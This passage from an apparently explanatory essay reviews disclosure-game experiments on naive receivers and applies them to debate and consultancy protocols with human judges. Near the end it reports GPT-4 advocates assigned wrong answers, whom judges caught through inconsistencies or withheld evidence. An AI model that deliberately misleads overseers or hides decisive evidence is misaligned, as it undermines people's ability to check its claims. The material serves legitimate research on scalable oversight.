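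Jin and colleagues separated these causes by looking at rounds in which the sender had disclosed the number, where naivete about silence cannot cause errors. Receivers still made mistakes. In the fixed-role sessions, they guessed 1.25 on average after seeing a 1 and 4.71 after seeing a 5. Random clicking moves guesses toward the middle from both ends, while generosity only raises them, so the pattern of errors across the five numbers shows how common each cause is.

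Jin and colleagues estimated that 11.4% of receivers were confused in the fixed-role sessions, compared with 7.8% of those who switched roles without feedback and 4.6% of those who switched with feedback. Generosity affected only 3% to 4% of decisions in each group. The researchers then applied these rates to the rounds in which the sender stayed silent and attributed the remaining error to naivete.

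Confusion at this level is not enough to explain the whole error in the fixed-role sessions. If a fraction of receivers click at random and everyone else guesses the true average, that fraction takes the place of χ in the formula, and it would have to be about 40% to account for the error. Jin and colleagues had set aside 5 of the 57 receivers in those sessions because they got more than three quarters of disclosed numbers wrong. Counting all five as confused raises the total to about 19%, roughly half of what is needed.

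The method assumes that people are no more confused by silence than by a number on the screen. That is doubtful, because silence is harder to interpret. Some of the error that Jin and colleagues attribute to naivete may therefore be confusion that arises only when the problem is hard. Confusion can't explain all of the error, though, because random guesses would not follow people's stated beliefs.

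Further sessions at New York University, with 212 people, tested generosity and risk aversion in other ways. Receivers overestimated silent senders by 0.45, close to the 0.48 at Harvard under the same conditions. Afterwards, 26 of them guessed once more against a computer that copied an earlier sender, so a high guess no longer benefited anyone else. Their guesses should have fallen if generosity had been the cause, but they rose by 0.21, a change small enough to be chance.

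Risk aversion doesn't explain much either. A risk-averse receiver might guess a little higher, to avoid a large loss if the hidden number turns out to be a 4 or a 5. In the fixed-role sessions, the ideal guess for someone indifferent to risk was about 1.62, slightly below the true average of 1.73 because the payoffs penalize large errors less than squared error does. Jin and colleagues calculated that one plausible degree of risk aversion would raise the ideal guess only to 1.67.

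### How naive, and how many people

After allowing for confusion and generosity, Jin and colleagues could only estimate a typical receiver's naivete, χ, to within wide ranges. These were 0.04 to 0.59 for the fixed-role sessions, 0.03 to 0.56 for people who switched roles without feedback, and 0.001 to 0.14 for those with feedback.

The ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in steps of one half. Suppose that the numbers senders don't report average 1.73 and that a receiver minimizes squared error. He expects an unreported number to be 1.73 + 1.27χ and guesses the nearest half. Every χ from about 0.02 to 0.41 puts his expectation between 1.75 and 2.25, so all these receivers guess 2. Their guesses therefore can't distinguish a slightly naive receiver from one who is 20 times as naive. The exact limits differ under the payoffs that Jin and colleagues used, but the reason is the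 same.

For both groups without feedback, the low end of the range is less than two standard errors from zero, so the estimates for a typical receiver are weak evidence of naivete on their own. The stated beliefs and the persistence of the error are stronger evidence. Jin and colleagues also report that their model fits the guesses after silence much better when it allows for naivete. That comparison is hard to interpret because the predictions they list for receivers without naivete vary with the hidden number exactly as they do when the number is on the screen, although a receiver facing silence cannot know the sender's number.

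When Jin and colleagues estimated χ separately for each person, most people came out near one extreme or the other, drawing either roughly the correct inference or almost none. The average of 0.40 therefore describes a mixed group in which few people are 40% naive, so a typical receiver may not be the right thing to estimate. Jin and colleagues accordingly wrote in the published abstract that "many" receivers were insufficiently skeptical, whereas the 2018 abstract had made the claim about receivers in general. For anyone who has to rely on a single judge, this is more worrying than mild naivete in everyone, because the outcome depends heavily on which kind of person the judge is.

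### Higher stakes and more numbers

Higher stakes did not clearly improve how receivers interpreted silence. At the end of the fixed-role sessions, Jin and colleagues had subjects make one more decision for ten times the usual payoff. The 57 receivers guessed a number that an earlier sender had withheld, with a computer standing in for the sender. They fell short of the best available payoff by 9.3%, compared with 10.5% in the main rounds, a difference well within chance. The senders' shortfall fell from 5.5% to 3.4%, so the stakes were evidently high enough to make people more careful. Each receiver made only one such guess, however, so a modest improvement might not have shown up.

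Another 84 people played with ten numbers instead of five, switching roles and receiving no feedback. Senders behaved much as before, disclosing a 3 out of 10 in 41% of cases, about as often as senders in the original game had disclosed a 2 out of 5. The hidden numbers averaged 2.62, and receivers guessed 3.42 on average. With the prior average now 5.5, the formula gives a χ of 0.28. Receivers therefore still guessed too high on the finer scale, though their error was somewhat smaller relative to the prior.

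### What feedback changes

Receivers who learned the hidden number after every round almost stopped making the mistake. The table shows the average guess minus the average hidden number in rounds where the sender stayed silent.

| Rounds | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, switching roles | Feedback, switching roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 16–30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
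| 31–45 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

In the last 15 rounds with feedback, the hidden numbers averaged 1.46 and receivers' guesses averaged 1.50. In the fixed-role sessions, the error was no smaller at the end than at the beginning.

Receivers seem to improve because they are shown particular mistakes. Those who had guessed too high lowered their next guess after silence by nearly 0.6 in the feedback sessions, compared with about 0.2 in the fixed-role sessions. Because very high guesses tend to be followed by lower ones whatever the person has learned, Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis using only moderate guesses of 2 to 3. The drop remained with feedback but mostly disappeared without it.

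Senders also moved toward full disclosure. In the last five rounds with feedback, they disclosed every 3 but only two thirds of their 2s. Receivers were guessing 1.43 after silence by then, so hiding a 2 hurt the sender, and receiver naivete cannot explain the remaining silence. Senders also failed to disclose everything in an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), where a computer with a fixed strategy played the receiver and there was no naive person to exploit.

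Summary information about senders was much less useful than feedback on each round. In the 2018 revision of the paper, receivers did not guess better after they saw how often senders disclosed each number. Among people without feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw the summary and 2.17 in the five rounds after it. Among people with feedback, it rose from 1.43 to 1.61. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were in the wrong direction. In the first version, Jin, Luca and Martin had reported that the summary improved guesses. They recommended such summaries to policymakers in a VoxEU column, as a more realistic measure than telling every customer the truth after every purchase.

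Receivers failed in this way even though they could have calculated the average hidden number directly from the summary. In the VoxEU column, Jin and colleagues distinguish between failing to anticipate what senders will do and failing to work out what silence means even when one knows what senders do, and they report evidence of both. The summary removes only the first difficulty.

What people learn from feedback may also not carry over well to new situations. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018) that varied how many numbers the sender could hold. Participants had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of numbers to another.

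The kind of feedback that worked in the laboratory is often missing outside it. Jin and colleagues contrast cereal, whose crunch a buyer can test every morning, with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, which a diner may never learn about. People buy houses and cars too rarely to learn much from experience. In a hidden-passage experiment, the experimenter can tell the judge the correct answer after each session, but this feedback is impossible when nobody knows the answer.

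### Films, vague claims and missing signals

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied cold openings, in which a studio releases a film without showing it to critics first. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, studios withhold their weaker films from critics, and audiences do not fully infer that a film without early reviews tends to be worse. The setting suits the theory better than most markets do, because everyone knows that the studio has a finished film it could show. But audiences may not be naive in the strict sense. Someone who never reads reviews won't notice that they are missing, so that person is inattentive rather than drawing too weak an inference from the absence. Inattention is a less likely explanation in the laboratory, where the blank space was in the middle of the screen.

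Benjamin Enke found that people neglect missing signals even when no strategic sender has withheld them. Naivete about senders may therefore be part of a broader habit of judging only from visible evidence. If so, warning people that a sender is biased would remove only part of the error. Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, also found that consumers are too optimistic about what marketers leave out, and examined interventions to make consumers deliberate more.

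Senders who can be vague have more ways to exploit a naive receiver than those who must either prove everything or say nothing. In the game with five numbers, suppose a sender with a 2 may truthfully say "at least 2". A skeptical receiver guesses 2. A fully naive receiver guesses 3.5, the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is better for the sender than the 3 she would get by staying silent. A sender with a 3 gains nothing by staying silent, but can say "at least 3" and get a guess of 4 from the naive receiver. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann studied vague disclosure with a model and an experiment, and found that rules requiring precision improve communication and leave naive receivers better off. They apply this to company disclosures, research findings and testimony in court. An earlier study by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) found that senders with middling information sometimes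 choose vague messages and that receivers misjudge what these mean.

Precision does not help if the receiver cannot understand the report. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report the truth but let them choose how complicated to make it. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this usually benefited them because receivers made systematic errors in reading the reports. The receivers' stated beliefs suggest that they knew why a sender would complicate a report, but they overestimated their own ability to decipher it. These receivers were bounded but not naive, as the judge in the Pashkov consultancy may have been.

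Silence might be easier to interpret when senders disclose some facts and withhold others, as real senders often do. A job applicant who lists only one good grade draws attention to the missing ones. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* builds on the experiment with five numbers to test this idea, comparing senders who have one attribute to reveal with senders who have several. People do better on problems with several possible cases when the presentation helps them consider every case, and showing a disclosed attribute next to a hidden one may have that effect. Advocates in a debate also show some passages and leave out others when they quote from a text. But a few quotations from a long story don't indicate which passages are missing, whereas the gaps in an applicant's list of grades are obvious.

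### Markets that did unravel

The best evidence against lasting naivete comes from experimental asset markets. In 1989 Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey had sellers decide whether to disclose an asset's quality to buyers, who competed for it in an auction. Jin and colleagues quote the 1989 paper's finding of "unravelling of both the prices paid for blind-bid items and the quality levels". In 1999 Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz compared verifiable disclosure with cheap talk in a financial market, and the reports in the disclosure condition converged on the unraveling prediction.

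Jin and colleagues respond that auctions leave room for other biases to affect what sellers disclose, especially when the winner pays the full winning bid. This is a fair reason to measure naivete in a simpler game, but the market results still need an explanation. An auction sells to the highest bidder, so one naive buyer can be enough to keep the price of an undisclosed item too high. This makes unraveling more surprising in an auction than between one sender and one receiver. A likely explanation is that buyers who overpaid found out what they had bought, and so received the same kind of feedback that nearly eliminated the error in the game with five numbers.

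Eyster and Rabin cite even the 1989 experiment as support for cursed equilibrium, because cursed buyers fail to infer the worst from silence, which lets sellers with moderately bad news hide it. This reading is compatible with the skeptical one if prices and disclosure moved toward full unraveling over time while buyers continued to pay too much. Eyster and Rabin also note that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than a χ of zero in every experiment they analyzed, except for one condition in one experiment.

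## What a second, opposed advocate does for a naive judge

Feedback nearly eliminated receivers' naivety in the game with five numbers, but a judge who never learns the truth cannot get that feedback. Another approach is to leave the judge naive and add a second sender who gains by revealing whatever the first one hides.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between senders is not generally enough to protect a receiver who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It can be enough if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the receiver is trying to advance the senders' welfare.

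Suppose two senders both know the number, want a high guess, and face a fully naive receiver who guesses 3 when nobody proves anything. Both will hide a 1 or a 2, so the second sender doesn't help the receiver. Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, mentions a similar prediction by Milgrom and Roberts that cigarette companies would not reveal the benefits of not smoking, however hard they compete for smokers.

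Now suppose the second sender wants a low guess. If the number is 1 or 2, she proves it, because a guess of 3 would be too high for her. If it is 4 or 5, the first sender proves it. If it is 3, both can stay silent and the guess is still right. The receiver gets every number right without inferring anything from silence.

The judge doesn't need a sensible starting guess. If he guessed 4 after silence, the second sender would prove a 1, 2 or 3, and the first would prove a 5. Only a 4 would stay hidden, and he would guess it correctly. Opposed senders can therefore make up for a lack of prior knowledge as well as skepticism.

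### Why a wrong decision cannot last

The general argument has the same form:

1. Suppose that the senders' reports lead the receiver to a decision that differs from the one he would make if he knew everything.
2. At least one sender prefers the fully informed decision.
3. That sender has the evidence and can prove it.
4. The receiver understands the proof and switches to the fully informed decision.
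5. That sender would therefore gain by changing her report, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

When one sender wants a higher guess and the other a lower one, one of them always wants to correct a wrong guess. The first wants to correct a guess that is too low, and the second a guess that is too high. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the general condition as one where, in every state of the world, some sender wants that state to be known.

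The condition can also hold when the receiver cares about the senders' welfare. Suppose an arbitrator wants to maximize the sum of two parties' gains. With full information he would choose a settlement worth 5 to one party and 3 to the other, but on the evidence so far he prefers one worth 6 and 1. The second party would gain by correcting him. Any settlement with a smaller total than the full-information settlement leaves at least one party worse off, so at least one party always has a reason to correct him.

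### Two answers and two advocates

Suppose the two answers in a debate, A and B, are equally likely to be correct. In four out of five stories, some passage proves the correct answer, and no passage in any story proves the wrong one.

When a single consultant is assigned a random answer, the judge sees a decisive passage in 40 of every 100 cases, because the consultant has to be defending the correct answer and the passage has to exist. In the other 60, a fully naive judge flips a coin and is right half the time, for a total accuracy of 70%. A judge who reasons correctly chooses the answer the consultant is not defending, which is right in 50 of those 60 cases, for a total accuracy of 90%.

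With an advocate on each side, the one defending the correct answer shows the passage whenever it exists. Both judges are then right in the 80% of cases with a passage and in half of the rest, so their accuracy is 90%. The second advocate adds 20 percentage points to the naive judge's accuracy and nothing to the skeptical judge's. The result would be the same in double consultancy, where neither advocate sees the other's case, because an advocate can show a passage without knowing what the other has argued.

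The naive judge does so well because the two advocates' silences cancel out. If neither produces a decisive passage, the judge should stay at even odds, as a naive judge does anyway.

In this example, a partly naive judge would have chosen correctly even with one consultant, because any suspicion tips an even choice. Partial naivety matters more when the judge starts out leaning one way. Suppose B is correct in three stories out of four and a consultant for B shows nothing decisive. The correct belief in B is then 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%, but a judge with a χ of 0.5 ends at 56% and chooses B. If an advocate for A is also present and shows nothing decisive either, the correct belief returns to 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%, which is the prior, so naivety again does no harm.

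All this depends on the two answers being equally easy to prove. Suppose instead that only B can be proved, again in four out of five of the stories where it is correct. Then the advocate for A never has proof to show, and the judge must again interpret the silence of the advocate for B.

| | Fully naive judge | Judge who reasons correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant, either answer provable | 70% | 90% |
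| Two advocates, either answer provable | 90% | 90% |
| Two advocates, only B provable | 70% | 90% |

### Facts that no quotation can prove

An answer can be unprovable because it says that something never happens. Suppose a question asks whether a ship's captain ever tells his crew that they are lost. An advocate can prove that he does by quoting the line, but proving that he doesn't requires the whole text, because each line is consistent with his having told them somewhere else in the story. Under the quotation limit in the New York University debates, showing a whole story would take about 111 turns.

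The advocate for "never" can still challenge the opponent to quote the line. If the opponent has read the story carefully and cannot find it, the captain probably said nothing. But a naive judge infers too little from silence. The advocate can help by explaining the inference, though an advocate arguing falsely for "never" can give the same explanation whenever an honest opponent has overlooked the line.

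Other facts are provable in principle but take up too much space. Suppose a story contains seven sentences that favor A and three that favor B, and each advocate may quote three. A judge who counts quotations sees a tie. A more careful judge could compare their strength. If the strength of each sentence is an independent uniform draw from 0 to 1, the third-best of seven averages 0.625, while the third-best of three averages only 0.25. The judge can therefore infer something about how much each advocate left out from the weakest quotation on each side. Even so, the limit cuts A's expected total from 3.5 to 2.25 and leaves B's at 1.5, so A's advantage is much less obvious than in the full text.

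### Advocates who miss things and judges who misunderstand

The argument assumes that a sender has any evidence that would help their case. In a hidden-passage experiment, either advocate may overlook or misread the crucial passage. If the advocate for the correct answer finds a decisive passage three times in four, the naive judge's accuracy in the two-answer example falls from 90% to 80%.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) adds a second sender to Dye's model, in which a sender may have no evidence to disclose. The senders' evidence is independent given the true state, and the receiver reasons correctly. If disclosure and concealment are both free, each sender discloses exactly what he would have disclosed alone, so the receiver gains the second sender's evidence but no extra candor from the first.

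If disclosure is costly, adding a second sender makes the first disclose less, even when their interests are opposed. In an example using their formula, each sender has evidence half the time, the evidence supports beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs 0.1 on the same scale. A lone sender who wants a high belief then withholds anything below about 0.52, and the receiver's belief after silence is about 0.42. Showing evidence that supports a belief of 0.52 gains him 0.1, which just covers the cost. When there is a second sender, the first expects the other's evidence to move the receiver's belief part of the way from 0.42 to 0.52 anyway. Showing his own evidence now gains him less than 0.1, so he withholds it.

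This loss can outweigh the value of the second sender's evidence and leave the receiver worse off than with one sender. When concealment is costly instead, each sender's disclosures encourage the other's. Kartik and colleagues say their results qualify the case for adversarial legal procedures, where preparing evidence is expensive.

In a debate, both disclosing and withholding evidence could hurt an advocate. Each quotation leaves less room for others, and an advocate may lose the judge's trust if the opponent exposes an omission. But the two advocates in a debate read the same story, so their evidence overlaps far more than it does in the model, and the model's results may not apply to debates.

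The judge must also understand the evidence. Pashkov's invoice settles the question only if the judge realizes that a paper taken from the Cubans and left in a stolen car will make investigators suspect the Cubans. An opponent can offer an innocent explanation for the invoice, and a judge who accepts it may still choose the wrong answer even with the decisive passage on the screen. An opposed advocate can make up for a judge's lack of access or suspicion, but the fourth step of the argument fails if the judge cannot follow the proof.

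### More disclosure, but no better guesses

Most laboratory experiments on competing senders have used a weaker form of competition, in which each sender knows only about its own product and cannot expose what a rival is hiding. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, adapted the game with five numbers for 173 people at the University of Nottingham, who played 30 rounds in fixed roles without feedback.

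In the baseline, each receiver faced one sender. In the competition treatment, each receiver faced two senders, each with a separate number. The receiver saw their messages side by side, guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer then selected the preferred sender with 75% probability and the other with 25%. Only the selected sender earned anything, and the receiver's pay depended on how accurately they had guessed that sender's number. Both senders still wanted high guesses, but each also wanted to be preferred.

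| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders disclosing a 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Senders disclosing a 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Senders disclosing a 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Senders disclosing a 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Senders disclosing a 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Average number after silence | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Average error | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| χ implied by the averages | 0.38 | 0.45 |

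Competition increased disclosure, especially of middling numbers. Receivers strongly preferred senders who disclosed. When one sender disclosed a number of 2 or more and the other disclosed nothing, receivers chose the first sender more than 90% of the time.

Receivers' guesses after silence hardly changed under competition. Senders withheld lower numbers, so the same guess meant a larger error, and the implied χ rose even though receivers may not have reasoned any differently. Receivers also guessed much the same about a silent sender whether or not the other sender had disclosed, although Sheth had expected that seeing one sender's number next to another's blank would make the blank more suspicious.

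Receivers still earned more when senders competed, because they had to guess less often and could favor senders who disclosed. When Sheth gave both senders equal weight, so that receivers could no longer favor one, the improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

In a related study, Montero Muñoz and Sheth (2019) tested consultation and additional context instead of competition, and found that receivers were about as naive as in the baseline.

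### When competition makes buyers less careful

Zhang and Stefan Penczynski's experiment gave sellers more evidence to select from. Each seller had a product worth between 200 and 1,000 points and chose which of ten pieces of evidence about it to show. The evidence was scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 100. Buyers did best by bidding what they believed the product was worth, and the instructions told them so. In one version, each buyer faced a single seller. In the other, four buyers each chose one of four sellers and then bid. The ten main sessions, which also tested whether sellers would pay for additional evidence, involved 160 students in Mannheim.

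Sellers showed an average of 4.7 of their ten pieces of evidence when alone and 6.2 when competing. They mostly picked favorable pieces, so the evidence they showed overstated the product's value by 75 points with one seller and 46 with four.

Buyers facing a single seller bid 67 points below the average of what they saw, which nearly corrected for the selection, and overbid by only about 6 points. Buyers facing four sellers bid only 14 points below the average and overbid by 25. They earned 42.7 points per round, compared with 40.5 for buyers facing a single seller, so almost all the benefit of the additional disclosure disappeared.

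Zhang then showed evidence from the earlier sessions to 93 new buyers, whose bids no longer affected any seller. They took off almost nothing, which suggests that buyers had not been overbidding as a kindness to sellers. Letting buyers choose the seller themselves, rather than making the choice for them, made no difference. In another version, Zhang grouped evidence from four sellers who had each originally faced a buyer alone, and presented it as a market of four. The original buyers had taken off 57 points on average in the corresponding early rounds, while the new buyers took off less than 1 and overbid by 56. Zhang noted that complexity might explain the difference, since the new buyers' screens were also more crowded.

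Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) report in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* that the increase in naivety replicates. They attribute it to framing, since merely describing a situation as competitive changed how buyers behaved. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take less care when they feel safer. In a companion paper, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) suggest that buyers adjust their skepticism appropriately in some contexts but not in others.

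Competition therefore increased disclosure in both experiments but did not improve receivers' inferences in either, and in Zhang's it made them worse. Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether competition increases disclosure. Sheth cites a 2005 study by Jin in which American health insurance organizations in more competitive areas became less likely to disclose their quality, while Zhang cites work by Burks and colleagues in which competition led banks to disclose more. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) shows that in theory, too, competition between firms may fail to protect naive customers.

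None of this refutes Milgrom and Roberts, because a seller who knows only about its own product cannot correct a rival's selective disclosure. Zhang also says that the experiment does not create strongly opposed interests. *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) comes closer to Milgrom and Roberts's setting, with two equally informed senders who have conflicting interests. Adding the second sender did not improve decisions. But these senders could misreport what they knew, at a cost, and a truthful sender had no verifiable evidence to prove the other wrong.

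In a debate about a hidden passage, unlike in these experiments, both advocates can read the same text and quote it against each other. But Zhang's results suggest a risk that the two-answer calculation leaves out. Judges who know that someone is arguing the other side may relax and infer even less from an advocate's silence than they would in a consultancy. This does no harm when the opponent can quote the missing passage, but it matters when the correct answer is that something never happened, because the silence is then the judge's only evidence.

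## Human judges who cannot read the passage

In a consultancy, a missing quotation may be the best clue the judge has. How much it should count against the consultant depends on how often consultants for each answer can find something good to quote. The earlier two-answer examples assumed that no passage ever proves a wrong answer, but in real stories a passage can seem to. Pashkov's remark about the United States, for example, looks decisive until one reads further.

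Suppose, for illustration, that a consultant defending the correct answer can produce a decisive-looking quotation 80% of the time, and one defending the wrong answer can do so 20% of the time. The judge starts with a belief of 0.5 that the consultant's answer is correct, and the consultant produces no such quotation. The chance that the consultant is right and produces no quotation is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the chance that the consultant is wrong and produces none is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A suitably skeptical judge's belief in the consultant's answer therefore falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, while a naive judge's belief stays at 0.5.

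A missing quotation is much weaker evidence against an answer when correct answers are also hard to prove. If debaters could find a decisive-looking quotation for only 30% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a judge who sees no quotation should lower their belief that the answer is correct only from 0.5 to 0.47.

An experimenter usually doesn't know these odds but can count verdicts. Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts the answer of a correct consultant, and b the rate at which the judge accepts the answer of an incorrect one. Half of all consultants are correct, so the judge is right in a/2 of all sessions by accepting and in (1 − b)/2 by rejecting. Adding these gives

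accuracy = (1 + a − b) / 2

In the example with odds of 80% and 20%, the skeptical judge accepts a consultant only when a quotation appears, so a is 0.8, b is 0.2, and accuracy is 80%. The naive judge also accepts every consultant with a quotation, but accepts each of the others with probability 50%, so a is 0.9, b is 0.6, and accuracy is 65%. The naive judge accepts more correct consultants as well as more incorrect ones, but is less accurate overall because incorrect consultants more often fail to find a quotation.

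### Judges who could skim the story

The first experiments of this kind let judges look at the story, and advocates' arguments did not help them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for one of two answers. Each argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

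The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the entire story. Sometimes they saw the story alone, sometimes with both sides' excerpts, and sometimes with both excerpts and arguments. They could click on an excerpt to find it in the story and read the text around it.

Excerpts helped judges, but adding arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that fooled hurried readers and that careful readers named as the best distractor. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

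The quantity of argument also swayed judges. When arguments were present, each additional excerpt made judges 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so length was no guide to which answer was correct. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the beginning or after some had misled them. These judges, who avoided the misleading arguments but also gave up the useful ones, were no more accurate than the others.

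Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer answered the other. In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments. The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot group of 32. They made one judgment after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, and each time they had up to five minutes and access to the story. For comparison, they judged other questions with the excerpts but no arguments.

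Judges could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made it worth answering if a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, so Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%. The table shows the final judgments.

| Worth answering at | Shown with the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
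| 60% sure | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% sure | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% sure | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Arguments made no significant difference under either rule. The slight harm they seemed to do under the 60% rule disappeared under the stricter one. Judges who saw arguments gave 7.4 points fewer wrong answers but also 7.5 points fewer right ones, so the answers they gave up had been right only about half the time. The stricter rule also came later, when judges had more practice and a reminder that abstaining was better than being wrong. Some had said after the pilot that they disliked appearing indecisive. The change in bonuses may therefore not be the only cause of these differences.

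Neither experiment tested a judge who depends on the advocates for evidence. A judge who suspects an omission can search the story for it, and a judge who has five minutes with the story and a set of clickable excerpts may learn little more from an argument.

### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story and let the judge ask questions and decide when to end each session. Nineteen people served as both advocates and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

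In a debate, the two advocates wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could contain 750 characters, including the 250 of quotation. A consultant had twice as much room for both, so a round of consultancy could contain as much text as a round of debate. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

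log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge chose to continue

A judge who stops immediately and reports 50% scores −1. A judge who reports 99% scores about −0.01 if right and −6.6 if wrong. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Judges were all paid by the hour, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard.

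Naivete also lowers a judge's expected score under this rule. In the example where belief should fall to 0.2, a judge who reports 0.2 has an expected score of −0.72, while one who stays at 0.5 gets −1. The difference of 0.28 equals the penalty for between five and six extra rounds.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With so few sessions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 percentage points. The difference remained just significant (p = 0.0487) when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences in skill between judges. The two protocols also started at different times, debates in February 2023 and consultancies in June, after some participants had left and others had joined. By then, both advocates and judges had more experience of debate but were new to consultancy, so it is hard to say which protocol the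 timing favored.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without a hidden passage in which human judges also improved after debate but not after consultancy.

Even a perfect judge would not have reached 100% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%, based on advocates' ratings of the questions. Accuracy also varied widely between judges, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them.

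### More quotations and worse verdicts

Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Judges in consultancies saw more verified text but still made more mistakes. The amount of genuine evidence is a poor guide to its value when one interested party has chosen all of it.

Under the scoring rule, judges in consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% and leaving. Judges in debates averaged −0.89. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% would have scored −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. Four rounds lowered the score by at most 0.2, so judges in consultancies lost about another 0.2 because their confidence did not match their accuracy.

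Michael and colleagues sorted judgments into 10-point bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. For final verdicts, the average gap was 11 points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Judges were overconfident at the top of the scale in both. In debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies.

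A judge who ignores a consultant's omissions will be too confident in the consultant's claims, and so will a judge who notices every omission but reads too much into the quotations. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't show which mistake a judge is making. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which asked people about COVID-19, found that consultancy also increased the confidence of some judges who stayed wrong.

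### GPT-4 as an advocate

Michael and colleagues also had human judges decide cases argued by GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. These figures do not differ significantly from each other or from the results with human advocates.

The totals are similar, but judges treated the two kinds of consultant very differently, as the acceptance rates in the table show. The 88% follows from the accuracy formula, assuming that human consultants were correct in exactly half of the sessions.

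| Consultant | Judge accepts a correct answer (a) | Judge accepts an incorrect answer (b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 80% |

Judges caught GPT-4 much more often when it was defending a wrong answer. In feedback sessions, participants said that it often gave itself away when they asked it to summarize the whole story or make the case for the other answer. It was also bad at withholding evidence. In a debate over Pashkov's arms sale, the GPT-4 advocate for the wrong answer quoted the report of an invoice in the stolen car, which the human consultant had carefully left out. The judge in that debate chose correctly, though with only 65% confidence.

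But judges also rejected about a quarter of GPT-4's correct answers, roughly twice the rate for human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges remained doubtful when they had neither caught the model in a lie nor seen a good case for the other side. GPT-4 quoted only 169 of the 500 characters allowed per round, and 26% of what it quoted was repetition. A judge who rejects consultants for offering little evidence will also reject honest consultants who are bad at finding it.

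Developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have made it worse at lying. The lack of a difference between debate and consultancy may therefore be due more to this model's weakness as an advocate than to the two protocols.

### Why judges chose wrongly

Michael and colleagues read the sessions between people that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes, often giving one session several labels. They called an advocate honest if the assigned answer was correct and dishonest otherwise. Their percentages correspond to about 25 consultancies and 24 debates, so one session changes a figure by about four percentage points. The last two columns below convert the percentages into rates per 100 sessions of each kind.

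| Cause | Share of consultancy errors | Share of debate errors | Per 100 consultancies | Per 100 debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 14 | – |
| Honest advocate did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% | 5 | 7 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest advocate | 20% | 38% | 5 | 6 |
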